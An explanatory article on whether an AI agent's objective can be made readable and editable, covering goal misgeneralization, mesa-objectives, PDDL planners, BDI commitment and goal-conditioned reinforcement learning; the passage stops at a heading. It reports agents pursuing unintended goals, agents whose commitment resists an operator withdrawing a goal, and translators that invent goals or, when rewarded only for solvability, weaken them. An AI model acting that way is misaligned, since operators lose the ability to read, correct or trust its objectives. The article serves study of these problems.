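# AI architectures with explicit goal inputs: can an agent's objective be made readable and editable by design?

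## What is an explicit goal input, and what is it for?

An explicit goal input is a part of an artificial agent designed to hold the agent's objective. It can be a variable, a vector of numbers, an image, a sentence or a function. The destination field in a car's satellite navigation unit is an example. The driver can read it to see where the unit is routing the car, and can enter another address without rebuilding the unit. Most agents that learn their behaviour from experience have no such input. Their objective, to the extent that they have one, is spread across the thousands to billions of numerical parameters (weights) of a neural network, and nobody can locate it.

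Research on the question mostly uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, one step at a time. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps observations to actions. After each step, a reward function assigns a number, the reward, and the return is the sum of rewards over a whole run. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state onwards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value of a starting state s₀ under a policy π as V_π(s₀) = E[Σ R(s_t, a_t)], the expected sum of the rewards R for the states s_t and actions a_t that follow, and the best policy maximizes this expected sum. Some agents also contain a world model, which predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions, and a planner, which uses such predictions to compare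 courses of action before the agent takes one. Agents that learn without a world model are called "model-free".

During training, an algorithm runs the agent many times and adjusts its weights to increase the return. At deployment, the weights usually stay fixed. The reward function is code in the training program, and the trained policy can run without it. Murphy's basic diagram of an agent includes an internal goal, g_t, which the policy uses to choose actions and the agent uses to compute its own rewards. But an ordinary policy network trained on a single task maps observations to actions and has no separate part that matches g_t.

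### The coin and the wall

This matters because a trained agent cannot be relied on to pursue whatever its reward function rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin yields a reward of 10 and everything else 0. In the training levels, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it to random reachable spots, the agent still ran and dodged as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

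In goal misgeneralization, a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) contrast this with an ordinary loss of competence, using one agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its past reward.

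The reward was correct in both experiments. In CoinRun, the training levels did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", and the learning algorithm produced a policy that goes right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but this fix helps only a designer who already suspects which two goals the training levels fail to distinguish.

Another test by Langosco and colleagues bears on whether anyone could have read the agent's goal. Their method trains both a policy and an estimate of the value function, which is a natural place to look for the goal. The value estimate was high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, so a reader would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall there. But when they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though its value estimate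 peaked just before the wall. The policy and the value estimate had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin.

### Two objectives, or none

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had already supplied terms for this kind of gap in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The base objective is the criterion by which the training algorithm chooses among possible networks. In reinforcement learning, it is generally the expected return. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the trained network itself applies. The term covers only mesa-optimizers (*mesa* is Greek for "below"), which are networks that internally search through possible plans or outputs and score them against an objective represented inside the network. Training scores only the behaviour, so any mesa-objective that produces good behaviour on the training levels can survive. For example,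 if a maze agent is rewarded for reaching doors and every door in training is red, it may learn to seek red things instead of doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may then go to the red objects.

In 2019, mesa-optimization was a theoretical concern. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that a small model-free agent had learned to plan in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They located plans in the network's internal states and confirmed by intervening on them that the plans shaped the agent's actions.

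Goal misgeneralization, however, does not require search or an internal representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues do not argue that the CoinRun agent searches over anything, and the definition that Shah and colleagues use requires only that the behaviour fit some unintended task. A network may therefore contain no objective to find, only a set of reflexes whose combined behaviour looks goal-directed.

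### What turns up inside an ordinary agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the inside of one of the maze agents from the CoinRun study, a network of 3.5 million weights that had learned to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending in part on how close the cheese was. At one layer, 11 of the network's 128 channels (grids of internal values) tracked the cheese's position. Raising just one of 32,768 values was often enough to send the agent to a spot the researchers chose. This control was only partial, because moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than any edit did. Other parts of the network must therefore also have carried the cheese's location.

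That is the most successful case in a small agent. *Searching for Goals* describes a similar attempt, with less encouraging results, on a 5-million-weight agent that plays a Minecraft-like survival game. Simple classifiers could predict the agent's likely next aims from its internal states, but no better than classifiers that saw only the contents of the game screen, and steering the agent with the internal-state classifiers failed. Transplanting small sets of weights from retrained copies did change what the agent pursued, but each set worked for only one aim. No common setting was found that someone could change to make the agent pursue any chosen target.

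Finding one copy of a goal in a language model does not guarantee that it is the copy the model relies on. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that carry a coding model's next sub-goal. These heads were enough to keep the model largely on task when the researchers blocked most other heads in the upper layers from accessing the description of that sub-goal. But performance also stayed largely intact when they blocked the 122 heads instead, and it fell sharply only when they blocked 250.

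*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion, that networks do not directly encode goals. Its evidence is an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A separate classifier could not tell from a network's raw weights which task the network had learned. These networks only classified data points, so I would not rely on the result for agents, but it does illustrate that many different sets of weights can do the same job.

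One response is to develop better tools. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes finding a trained network's internal search process and rewiring it to pursue a target we choose. This assumes that capable networks contain a general search process that accepts new targets. A commenter objected that the chess engine Stockfish searches quickly because it uses heuristics that are good only for judging who will win, and these would be useless for a target such as keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and carry over from one goal to another. The dispute is unresolved for advanced systems, but the survival-game agent, at least, seems closer to what the commenter described.

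### Three places to put a goal

The other response is to build the place for the goal before training starts. Designs differ in what they put there.

The simplest design gives the policy a goal g as a second input, alongside the state s. This is called a goal-conditioned policy and is usually written π(a | s, φ(g)), the probability of action a given the state and an encoding φ of the goal. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires a good encoding to keep enough information for the best possible behaviour and to drop anything irrelevant to reaching the goal. The designer provides the goal input, but the network has to learn how to use it during training, and nothing in the architecture forces it to use the goal at all.

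A second design moves the objective out of the policy into a separate function. The planner proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts where each would lead, and a cost function scores the predicted outcomes, with lower scores better. (A cost function is a reward function with its sign reversed.) The architecture that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed uses this design. Changing the function changes the goal the planner works towards. Hubinger and colleagues discussed an early version under the name "hard-coded optimization", in which engineers write the search and a learned component supplies only the objective. They also noted that if the objective is learned from examples, it is undetermined in situations unlike those examples. The CoinRun problem then recurs in the cost function.

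The oldest design represents the goal in symbols, such as *holding(red key)*, and gives it to a planner that searches for actions that would make the statement true. Training does not affect the goal, and a hand-written planner uses it because it is programmed to. The link between the symbol and the world remains uncertain, because another part of the system has to decide which object counts as the red key.

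### Two agents in a gridworld

Suppose two agents learn to fetch objects in a grid of squares containing a red key and a blue ball, which are in new positions each run. Agent A is an ordinary policy, trained with a reward of 1 for fetching the red object. Agent B has the same network plus one extra input, a colour c. The training program picks c at random before each run and gives B the same reward for fetching the object of that colour. After enough training, A and B behave alike whenever c is red.

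One can inspect agent A by watching it, but watching would also have led an observer to believe that the CoinRun agent was after coins. A better method is to offer it objects that distinguish between the possible goals, such as a red ball and a blue key. Brown and Young (2026) did this with 108 agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each agent in mazes on one goal object or on two in succession, where each object had a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Then they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and counted which it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Colour mattered more in an earlier maze test by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a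 yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. Nobody could have predicted either result from the reward function, because the training reward was the same whether the agent pursued the colour or the shape.

Editing agent A means retraining it or changing its internal states. The maze agent with the cheese shows how much changing internal states can achieve. As for retraining, Brown and Young found that what an agent learned to value in its first round of training persisted after a second round with a different goal object, even for features the new object lacked.

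With agent B, inspecting means reading c and editing means setting c to blue before the run, and neither takes special tools. But c is only a label on an input, and how useful it is for inspecting or editing depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

### Obedience, denotation and completeness

A goal input keeps its promise only if it meets three conditions.

Obedience means that the agent's behaviour changes as it should when someone changes the goal input. Suppose the training program had put a single object in the grid each time, always of the requested colour. Agent B could then have earned full reward by walking to whatever object was there, without using c. In a grid with two objects, it might go to the nearer one regardless of c. Robots that take written instructions can fail in a similar way. An easy check is to keep the grid fixed, change c, and see whether the path changes.

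Denotation is the state of the world that the goal input's content picks out for the agent. It needs to match what the reader takes the content to mean. In the original grid the red object was always a key and the blue one always a ball, so B may have learned to treat "red" as "the key". It would still pass the obedience check on every grid of the kind it trained on, going to one object for "red" and to the other for "blue". But if the grid had a red ball and a blue key, and c were set to red, B would fetch the blue key. The input would still control the agent, but the reader would have misunderstood what the input means. This is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun, except that it lies in the meaning of one word instead of in the agent's weights as a whole.

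Completeness means that the goal input holds all of the agent's objectives. If the reward also subtracted 0.1 for every step, as it did in Brown and Young's mazes, Agent B would learn to hurry as well as to fetch. No value of c would show this second objective or turn it off, so an operator who reads "red" and expects B to walk around the flower bed may see it go straight across. Completeness is the hardest condition to check, because the tester must look for objectives that nobody wrote down. Some may be left over from earlier training. If B had started as a copy of A, with the colour input added afterwards, its first training might still pull it towards red objects when c is set to blue.

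## How do classical planners and belief-desire-intention agents hold goals?

A classical planner reads its goal, a logical formula, from a file before it starts. Of all the designs with an explicit goal input, it is the most like the satellite navigation unit.

### A goal formula and three blocks

The format goes back to STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. In STRIPS, a world state is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts that the action adds to the set or deletes from it. The successor language PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) dates from 1998 and is now the standard. A planning problem in PDDL consists of two files (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026, *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*). The domain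 file defines the actions and the predicates, such as *on(x, y)* for "x is on y". The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

The goal usually describes only part of the world. In the notation of *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a state s satisfies a goal G if s ⊇ G, which means that s contains every fact in G and may contain others. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one that satisfies G.

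Take three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The initial state is *on(C, A)*, *on(A, table)*, *on(B, table)*, *clear(B)* and *clear(C)*, where "clear" means that nothing is on top. There is one action, *move(x, y, z)*, which takes x from y and puts it on z. Its preconditions are *on(x, y)*, *clear(x)* and *clear(z)*. It adds *on(x, z)* and *clear(y)*, and deletes *on(x, y)* and *clear(z)*, except that the table always counts as clear. If the goal is *on(A, B)* and *on(B, C)*, the shortest plan is:

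1. *move(C, A, table)*, which makes A clear
2. *move(B, table, C)*
3. *move(A, table, B)*

Replacing the goal with *on(C, B)* and *on(B, A)* requires no retraining and no changes to the planner, the domain file or the initial state. The new plan is *move(C, A, table)*, *move(B, table, A)*, *move(C, table, B)*.

If the goal is only *on(A, B)*, two moves are enough and C ends up on the table. The planner does not warn a user who expected a tower of three. The preference for short plans is also an objective, but it is usually in the planner's settings rather than the goal formula. PDDL 2.1, a later version of the language, handles durations and quantities and lets users specify what the plan should minimize or maximize, so they can write down this second objective too.

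### What soundness guarantees

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and a program can check a plan's validity mechanically. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tests each action's preconditions against the current state, then tests whether the goal holds at the end. Both tests take place within the planning model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) likewise defines a valid plan relative to an explicit transition model, the rules by which an action turns one state into the next.

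The plan is therefore guaranteed to achieve the goal only if the initial state is accurate and the actions work as described. According to Balyo and colleagues, classical planning usually assumes that nothing changes except through the agent's actions, that every action has a predictable outcome, and that the agent can observe the whole state. If somebody has glued C to A, the three-step plan above is still valid, but it will fail at the first step.

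Soundness also doesn't guarantee an answer in reasonable time. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, but ten blocks have almost 59 million. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is in general PSPACE-complete. Such a problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects, as Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹*. Planners often do much better than the worst case, but no known method is fast on every problem, so users set a time limit. A sound planner that reaches the limit returns no plan, so its failure is at least visible, unlike that of the CoinRun agent, which competently carried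 out the wrong task.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A classical planner works out the whole plan before the agent acts, which suits an environment that doesn't change. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are meant for an environment that changes while they plan and act. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that intentions are more than a combination of beliefs and desires. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) summarize Bratman's notion of intention as a partial plan that the agent is committed to carrying out. For example, someone who intends to fly to Sydney on Friday may not yet know how to get to the airport, but has stopped weighing whether to go and arranges other things around the trip.

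Four years later, Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, gave an engineering argument for the same division, using air traffic control as an example. The system may have to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while maximizing runway use, and it may be impossible to do all three. The wind can also change while the system is still computing. A program that reconsiders everything at each step loses time it needs for acting, and one that never reconsiders may follow a plan that no longer works. They proposed storing the chosen course of action as a separate component, the intentions, and reconsidering it only after a significant change. At the time, a system of this type called OASIS was being tested at Sydney airport.

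In the software, the psychological terms refer to data structures. Beliefs are a database of facts, desires are a set of objectives, and intentions are plans in progress. The Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff, Amy Lansky and others developed at the research institute SRI International in the 1980s, became the model for later BDI software. It runs in a loop. The program takes in new events and searches a library of plans, which people write in advance, for those that respond to the events and fit its current beliefs. It then adds a selected plan to the intentions, executes a step, and removes whatever has finished or become impossible. One early version, with more than 100 stored plans, diagnosed faults in the space shuttle's thrusters in simulator tests.

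AgentSpeak, a programming language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, reduces this to rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a body of steps. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives the example of walking to a location, a reasonable plan if the location is close. The steps can include sub-goals, which trigger further rules.

Predicting such an agent requires reading its beliefs as well as its goals. In an example from the 1991 paper, an agent that believes having a tooth filled always hurts can have the goal of a filling without having the goal of pain. This is sensible as a theory of intention, but it means that a consequence the agent fully expects may appear only among its beliefs.

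### Withdrawing a goal

Deleting the goal behind an intention may not stop the agent from acting on it, because an intention is meant to outlast the deliberation that produced it. Whether the agent stops depends on what Rao and Georgeff call the commitment strategy. In their 1995 paper, a blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent accepts changes to its beliefs and drops commitments accordingly. An open-minded agent accepts changes to both its beliefs and its desires, and drops commitments accordingly.

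Suppose an agent is on its way to fetch the red key when the operator deletes that goal. The open-minded agent stops, but the single-minded agent carries on because only a change in its beliefs can release it. The operator could still stop it by entering a false belief, for instance that the key no longer exists. This belief would not stop the blindly committed agent, which keeps going until it believes it has the key.

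Single-minded commitment became the widely accepted strategy. It makes sense for a robot that ought to finish its jobs, but it is a poor default if people should be able to edit the goal. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) offered an early remedy by making the conditions for dropping a goal an explicit part of the theory. In one variant, "relativized" commitment, the agent may also drop a goal when some specified condition holds. An operator can then delete the goal by cancelling the request, but only if a programmer has made cancellation one of those conditions beforehand.

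### Goals as states and goals as labels

Goals in this software are either procedural or declarative. A procedural goal is a label that triggers stored steps. Goals in AgentSpeak and a related language called 3APL are of this kind, and such a goal "is in effect a plan", according to *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017). A declarative goal describes a state to bring about, as the formula in PDDL does. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues start from this distinction, calling the two kinds "goals-to-do" and "goals-to-be", and design a language, GOAL, around the declarative kind.

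A caretaker robot's program might contain a goal labeled *lock_up*, which triggers two steps: close the front door, then press the button on the wall panel. When the programmer wrote this, the button locked the door. Later the building gets a new panel, on which the same button only switches off the lights. The robot's list of goals still shows *lock_up*. Both steps run without an error, the program removes the goal from the list as completed, and the door stays unlocked all night. Nothing in the program compares the result with the meaning of the label. The robot would have done the same if the programmer had used *g17* instead of *lock_up* throughout. So a goal written by hand in plain English can reliably control an agent and still mislead a reader, because the label may not describe what the agent's actions achieve.

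An agent written in GOAL would hold the sentence *locked(front_door)* in a goal base, next to a separate belief base. No goal may follow from the agent's beliefs, and no single goal may contradict itself. Two goals may contradict each other, such as being at home and being at the cinema, since the agent can achieve them at different times. By default, the agent drops a goal only when its beliefs imply that the goal has been achieved. After the robot presses the wrong button, a sensor in the lock reports no change, so *locked(front_door)* stays in the goal base and a reader can at least see that the job is unfinished. But if the programmer had connected *locked* to a sensor that registers only whether the door is shut, the goal would vanish just as *lock_up* did.

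GOAL also does not search for a plan. The programmer writes rules that link beliefs and goals to actions. De Boer and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping agent whose goal is to have bought two particular books. Under one rule, the agent pays for the shopping cart if it contains a book the agent has the goal of buying. Paying covers everything in the cart, so the agent would presumably also buy any other item the user had left there.

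A GOAL agent can withdraw a goal with an action called *drop*. Dropping *bought(first book)* removes every goal that implies it, including the combined goal of having both books, and leaves the goal of buying the second. Because *drop* is one of the agent's own actions, the programmer has to include a rule that triggers it when the user cancels an order.

### Who writes the symbols?

All these designs depend on someone writing down the predicates and what each action does to them, or else the stored plans. For three blocks, that takes a few lines. For a warehouse or a video game, it takes an expert, who then has to maintain the model. The goal formula can also only contain predicates that this person has defined. "Stack the blocks neatly" has no translation until someone decides which facts make a stack neat. (Planners with learned world models avoid writing the model by hand, but usually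 give up the readable symbols as well.)

Balyo and colleagues work for a company that uses planning to test video games. An expert writes the domain file once per game and changes it only when the game changes significantly, and the initial state comes straight from the game. Writing goals is the bottleneck, because every test needs a new goal and the testers do not know PDDL. This makes it an obvious task for a language model.

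### Language models as translators

In this approach, a language model translates a request into PDDL and an ordinary planner finds the plan. It began as a workaround for language models' weakness at planning. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33 of 100 block problems directly. When it wrote PDDL instead, 64 of the files were solvable and 60 of the resulting plans were correct. Later models plan much better on their own, and o3-mini was already an exception in that study. Translation is still useful because it produces a formula that someone can check.

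To measure how often that formula is wrong, Balyo and colleagues collected 90 requests from employees, more than half of them written by people who had never used PDDL. The available predicates and objects could express 45 of the requests. Six models from 2025 had to write a goal for each of these and decline the rest, and they were right in 92% to 96% of cases. Each model invented a goal for two to four of the requests it should have declined. These errors are more worrying than the others because an invented goal looks like any other in the file, and a planner may well find a plan for it. An earlier version of the prompt, which did not list reasons why a request might be inexpressible, had led to many more of them.

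A planner's ability to solve a translated problem is weak evidence that the translation is right. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) measured both solvability and equivalence in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. They used *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether two PDDL problems are equivalent by turning both into graphs and comparing their structure. With one worked example in the prompt and up to two rounds of repair, the small model GPT-4.1 mini produced files of which a planner could solve 83%, but only 42% were equivalent to the reference. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 reached 93% without the example and 98% with it, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100% in both cases. These results supersede the 24.8% to 34.2% that a survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), still quoted in August 2026. They may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because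 the benchmark's descriptions are formal and already close to PDDL in structure.

The results are less clear for problems with durations and quantities. Of the files from the two stronger models, 93% to 100% passed all of the automatic checks, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. This test is strict, and some of the mismatches may be harmless differences in encoding, but others are real errors. In these experiments, the files repeatedly left out or misstated the line that specifies what to minimize, so part of the objective was missing or wrong. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) found a similar split in scheduling tasks, where translations matched 99% of the actions but only about 1% of the goals.

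Training a translator only to produce files that the planner can solve can make its translations less faithful. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 22% of the solvable translations from untrained models departed from the task, depending on the model. After reinforcement learning with solvability as the only reward, the figure was 36%, and over a third of these translations had weakened the goal. This reward can encourage weaker goals because they are easier to solve. In the blocks example, if the request is for A on B and B on C, a file containing only *on(A, B)* earns the same reward as one containing both conditions. The paper's method, which also trains the model to score and repair translations, reduced the figure to 6.4%.

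Anyone who reads PDDL can easily see when a goal has been weakened in this way, which is not true of a goal in a network's weights. But most people who need a translator cannot read PDDL. In experiments by Rosa and colleagues, having a second language model check the translation did not help much. They reviewed 24 of the checker's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, and it had accepted three translations that were unfaithful to the request. They suggest explaining the formula to the user in ordinary language, but have not yet tested this.

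## How does a neural network learn to take a goal as input?

A neural network starts with random weights, so unlike a classical planner, it has to learn which states each goal input refers to and how to reach them. Most methods train the network on the agent's own attempts, including the failed ones.

In the formal setting, a goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) trains with a separate reward function r_g for each goal, which might pay 1 whenever the agent is at g and 0 otherwise. The value function takes the goal as an input too:

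V(s, g) = E[Σ γᵗ r_g(s_t, a_t)]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come. Most methods also use Q(s, a, g), the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy.

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, showed that a single network can learn V(s, g), the value of state s for goal g, for many goals, including goals it never trained on. One of their designs encodes the state and the goal as separate vectors, then multiplies them. In a small gridworld with lava, they gave the network the correct values for half of the goals, and it produced useful policies for the other half. In a maze with four rooms, a network trained only on goals in three of them could guide the agent to goals in the fourth. This transfer depended on the network having already seen the fourth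 room's squares as states, which had the same format as the goals.

### What counts as reaching a goal

The value function V(s, g) depends on what it means to "reach g". Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues distinguish three common meanings in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026). The agent may earn a reward for every step it spends at g, so it should get there and stay. It may have to be at g at exactly step K, or it may have to reach g at least once by step K. They prove that these goals can require different policies in the same environment.

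In one example, an agent has to cross a river. It can jump, which rarely works (8% of the time from one spot), or walk to a bridge, which takes longer. The better choice depends on the deadline and how heavily later rewards are discounted. The goal input specifies the far bank in every case, so an operator can't tell from it whether the agent will jump. The agent's preference between speed and reliability is part of its objective, but it comes from the training reward, so the goal input is incomplete. The same problem arose when the step penalty made Agent B cross the flower bed.

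Modirshanechi and colleagues also prove that, under all three meanings, if a policy does well across goals, its future course depends strongly on the goal it receives. This is reassuring about the obedience of good policies, but the theorem averages over goals drawn evenly from all states, so a network trained on a narrow range of goals can earn a high return without this sensitivity.

### Hindsight relabelling

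Early in training, an agent almost never reaches the goal it is given, so nearly every attempt earns the same reward and the agent learns little from it. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) solved this by treating attempts afterwards as if the agent's goal had been to reach wherever it ended up.

For example, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid might start at square (1, 1) with the goal (5, 5). It receives a reward of 0 for a move that ends at the goal and −1 for any other move.

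1. The agent moves right, right, up and right. It ends at (4, 2), far from its goal.
2. The program stores the four moves with the goal (5, 5). Each has a reward of −1.
3. A function m, which the designer supplies, works out which goal the final state satisfies. Here it is (4, 2).
4. The program stores the same four moves again with (4, 2) in place of (5, 5) and recomputes the rewards, which are now −1, −1, −1 and 0.
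5. The learning algorithm updates Q on a random sample from both sets.

From the second set, the network can learn that moving right from (3, 2) is worth 0 when the goal is (4, 2). Ignoring discounting, the value drops by 1 for each earlier move. After many runs with different endings, the network has examples of reaching squares all over the grid, and it can begin to generalize to (5, 5).

The substitution is valid because the goal doesn't affect how the world responds, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains. Moving right from (3, 2) leads to (4, 2) whatever the agent was trying to do. But an agent with the goal (4, 2) might have chosen other moves, so the method needs an "off-policy" algorithm, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose. It also needs a reward that the program can recompute for any goal.

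Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on strings of bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a target string. A standard algorithm learned the task only for strings of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it managed 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ possible states. A simulated robot arm then had to push a box to a target, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best version relabelled each move with several states from later in the same run, not just the last one. Training on many goals was also faster than training on a single goal, so the goal input helped performance here.

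The function m determines what a goal refers to during training. For the arm, m returned the position of the box or puck and ignored everything else in the state, so no goal could specify that the gripper should be out of the way afterwards. Outside the simulator, the agent also depends on the system that measures the state. When the researchers moved the lifting policy to a physical robot, it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, because a camera system estimated the box's position with small errors. After they retrained it with noise added to the observations, it succeeded in all 5.

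### Imitating relabelled runs

Goal-conditioned supervised learning, which Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves out rewards and value functions altogether. It treats each relabelled run as a demonstration by an expert. From the run above, the program takes every state, the action the agent took there, and each square the agent reached later. Four moves yield ten such examples. The network then learns to predict the action from the state and the later square g′, by maximizing the average of log π(a | s, g′). (The same recipe works with a target score in place of g′.)

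This method is simple and stable, but it imitates bad routes as readily as good ones. If the agent had walked in a circle before arriving at (4, 2), the circle would count as part of the demonstration. The method also discards evidence that a run's actions were a poor way to reach B when the run aimed for B and ended at C. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each run twice, as a demonstration of how to reach C and as a negative example for B. A second network learns from the agent's own runs which states are a few steps apart, and its estimate of how close C is to B determines how much weight the negative example gets. In the paper's experiments, this approach matched or beat the leading methods based on imitation or on hindsight relabelling.

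### Contrastive reinforcement learning

In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned the problem into telling real futures from random ones. The program picks a state and action from a stored run and pairs them with a state that came later in that run, usually soon after. It also pairs them with a state picked at random from all the runs. A network called the critic learns to give the real pair a high score and the random pair a low one.

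The best possible critic has the score

f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g later | s, a) / p(g) ]

where p(g) is how often g comes up among all the sampled future states. Suppose that the red key's square makes up 5% of those states. If stepping right raises the share to 20%, the score for stepping right is log(0.20/0.05), or about 1.4. If stepping left lowers it to 2%, the score is about −0.9. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest scores. Since p(g) is the same for every action, it does not affect the choice.

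The critic learns from runs in which the agent was pursuing many different goals, so it estimates the chance that the agent reaches g while behaving as it does on average. This may be lower than the chance when the agent is trying to reach g. An action that helps only if the agent goes on to pursue g may therefore get too low a score. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the method converges, but only for a version that discards some of the training examples.

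In standard contrastive reinforcement learning, the policy receives the goal as raw coordinates, which can mislead it when, for example, a wall blocks the straight path to the goal. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) instead gave the policy the goal's direction and distance in the critic's learned space, where distance tends to reflect how far the agent must travel. They also had the agent head for intermediate waypoints during training. Success rates rose on seven of nine simulated tasks. On the easiest of three pushing tasks for a robot arm, the average success rate rose from 4% to 55%, and to 74% when the waypoints were left out. On a task where a four-legged robot had to move a ball to a target, the rate fell from 23% to 13%, mostly because of the waypoints.

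An operator would still enter ordinary coordinates, and the critic's encoder would translate them. On the hardest maze, however, every version reached the goal in fewer than 20% of runs. An agent can head for the right place and get stuck, so the low rate does not by itself show disobedience. But it makes obedience harder to check from where the agent ends up.

### Successor features

A goal state is a narrow kind of objective. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) note that an agent trained to reach single states needs further training to go to the nearer of two targets or to avoid forbidden squares on the way. For such tasks, the input has to describe a reward function.

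Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, do this for rewards that are weighted sums. The designer chooses a list of features φ, each of which measures something about a step, and the reward is r = φ · w, where w holds one weight per feature. The value of an action under a policy π is then

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ φ_t · w] = E[Σ γᵗ φ_t] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The weights w do not change during a run, so they factor out of the sum. This leaves the successor features ψ, the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect to collect under π. A network can learn ψ without knowing w.

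Return to the grid with the flower bed. Let the first feature be 1 on the move that fetches the red key, and the second be 1 on each move that ends in the flower bed. The agent has learned two policies. One walks straight across, stepping on three flower-bed squares and reaching the key on the fourth move. The other walks around and reaches the key on the eighth. With γ = 0.9, their values from the start are:

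| Policy | ψ for key | ψ for flower bed | Value if w = (1, 0) | Value if w = (1, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0.73 | 2.71 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Around | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With the first setting of w, the agent crosses the flower bed. Changing the second weight to −0.2 makes it go around, without retraining, and any weight below about −0.09 would do the same. The operator can also read w, because a person chose the features. The goal input now includes the agent's reluctance to step on flowers, which Agent B's colour label left out.

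The agent chooses among stored policies using generalised policy improvement. In each state, it computes ψ(s, a) · w for every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) combined this rule with deep networks. If the predictions are exact, the agent does at least as well as the best stored policy, but the best possible policy for a new w may not be stored. For example, an agent with only the straight-across policy could predict exactly how many flowers it would trample and still trample them. A later version does not depend on a fixed store because it trains a policy that takes w as an input.

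*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) notes that if w is unknown, linear regression can find it from examples of states and their rewards. The restriction to the chosen features is harder to overcome. If no feature counts puddles, no setting of w can give the agent the goal of avoiding them. Being able to set any square as the goal would take one feature per square, or infinitely many features in a continuous space.

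### The forward-backward representation

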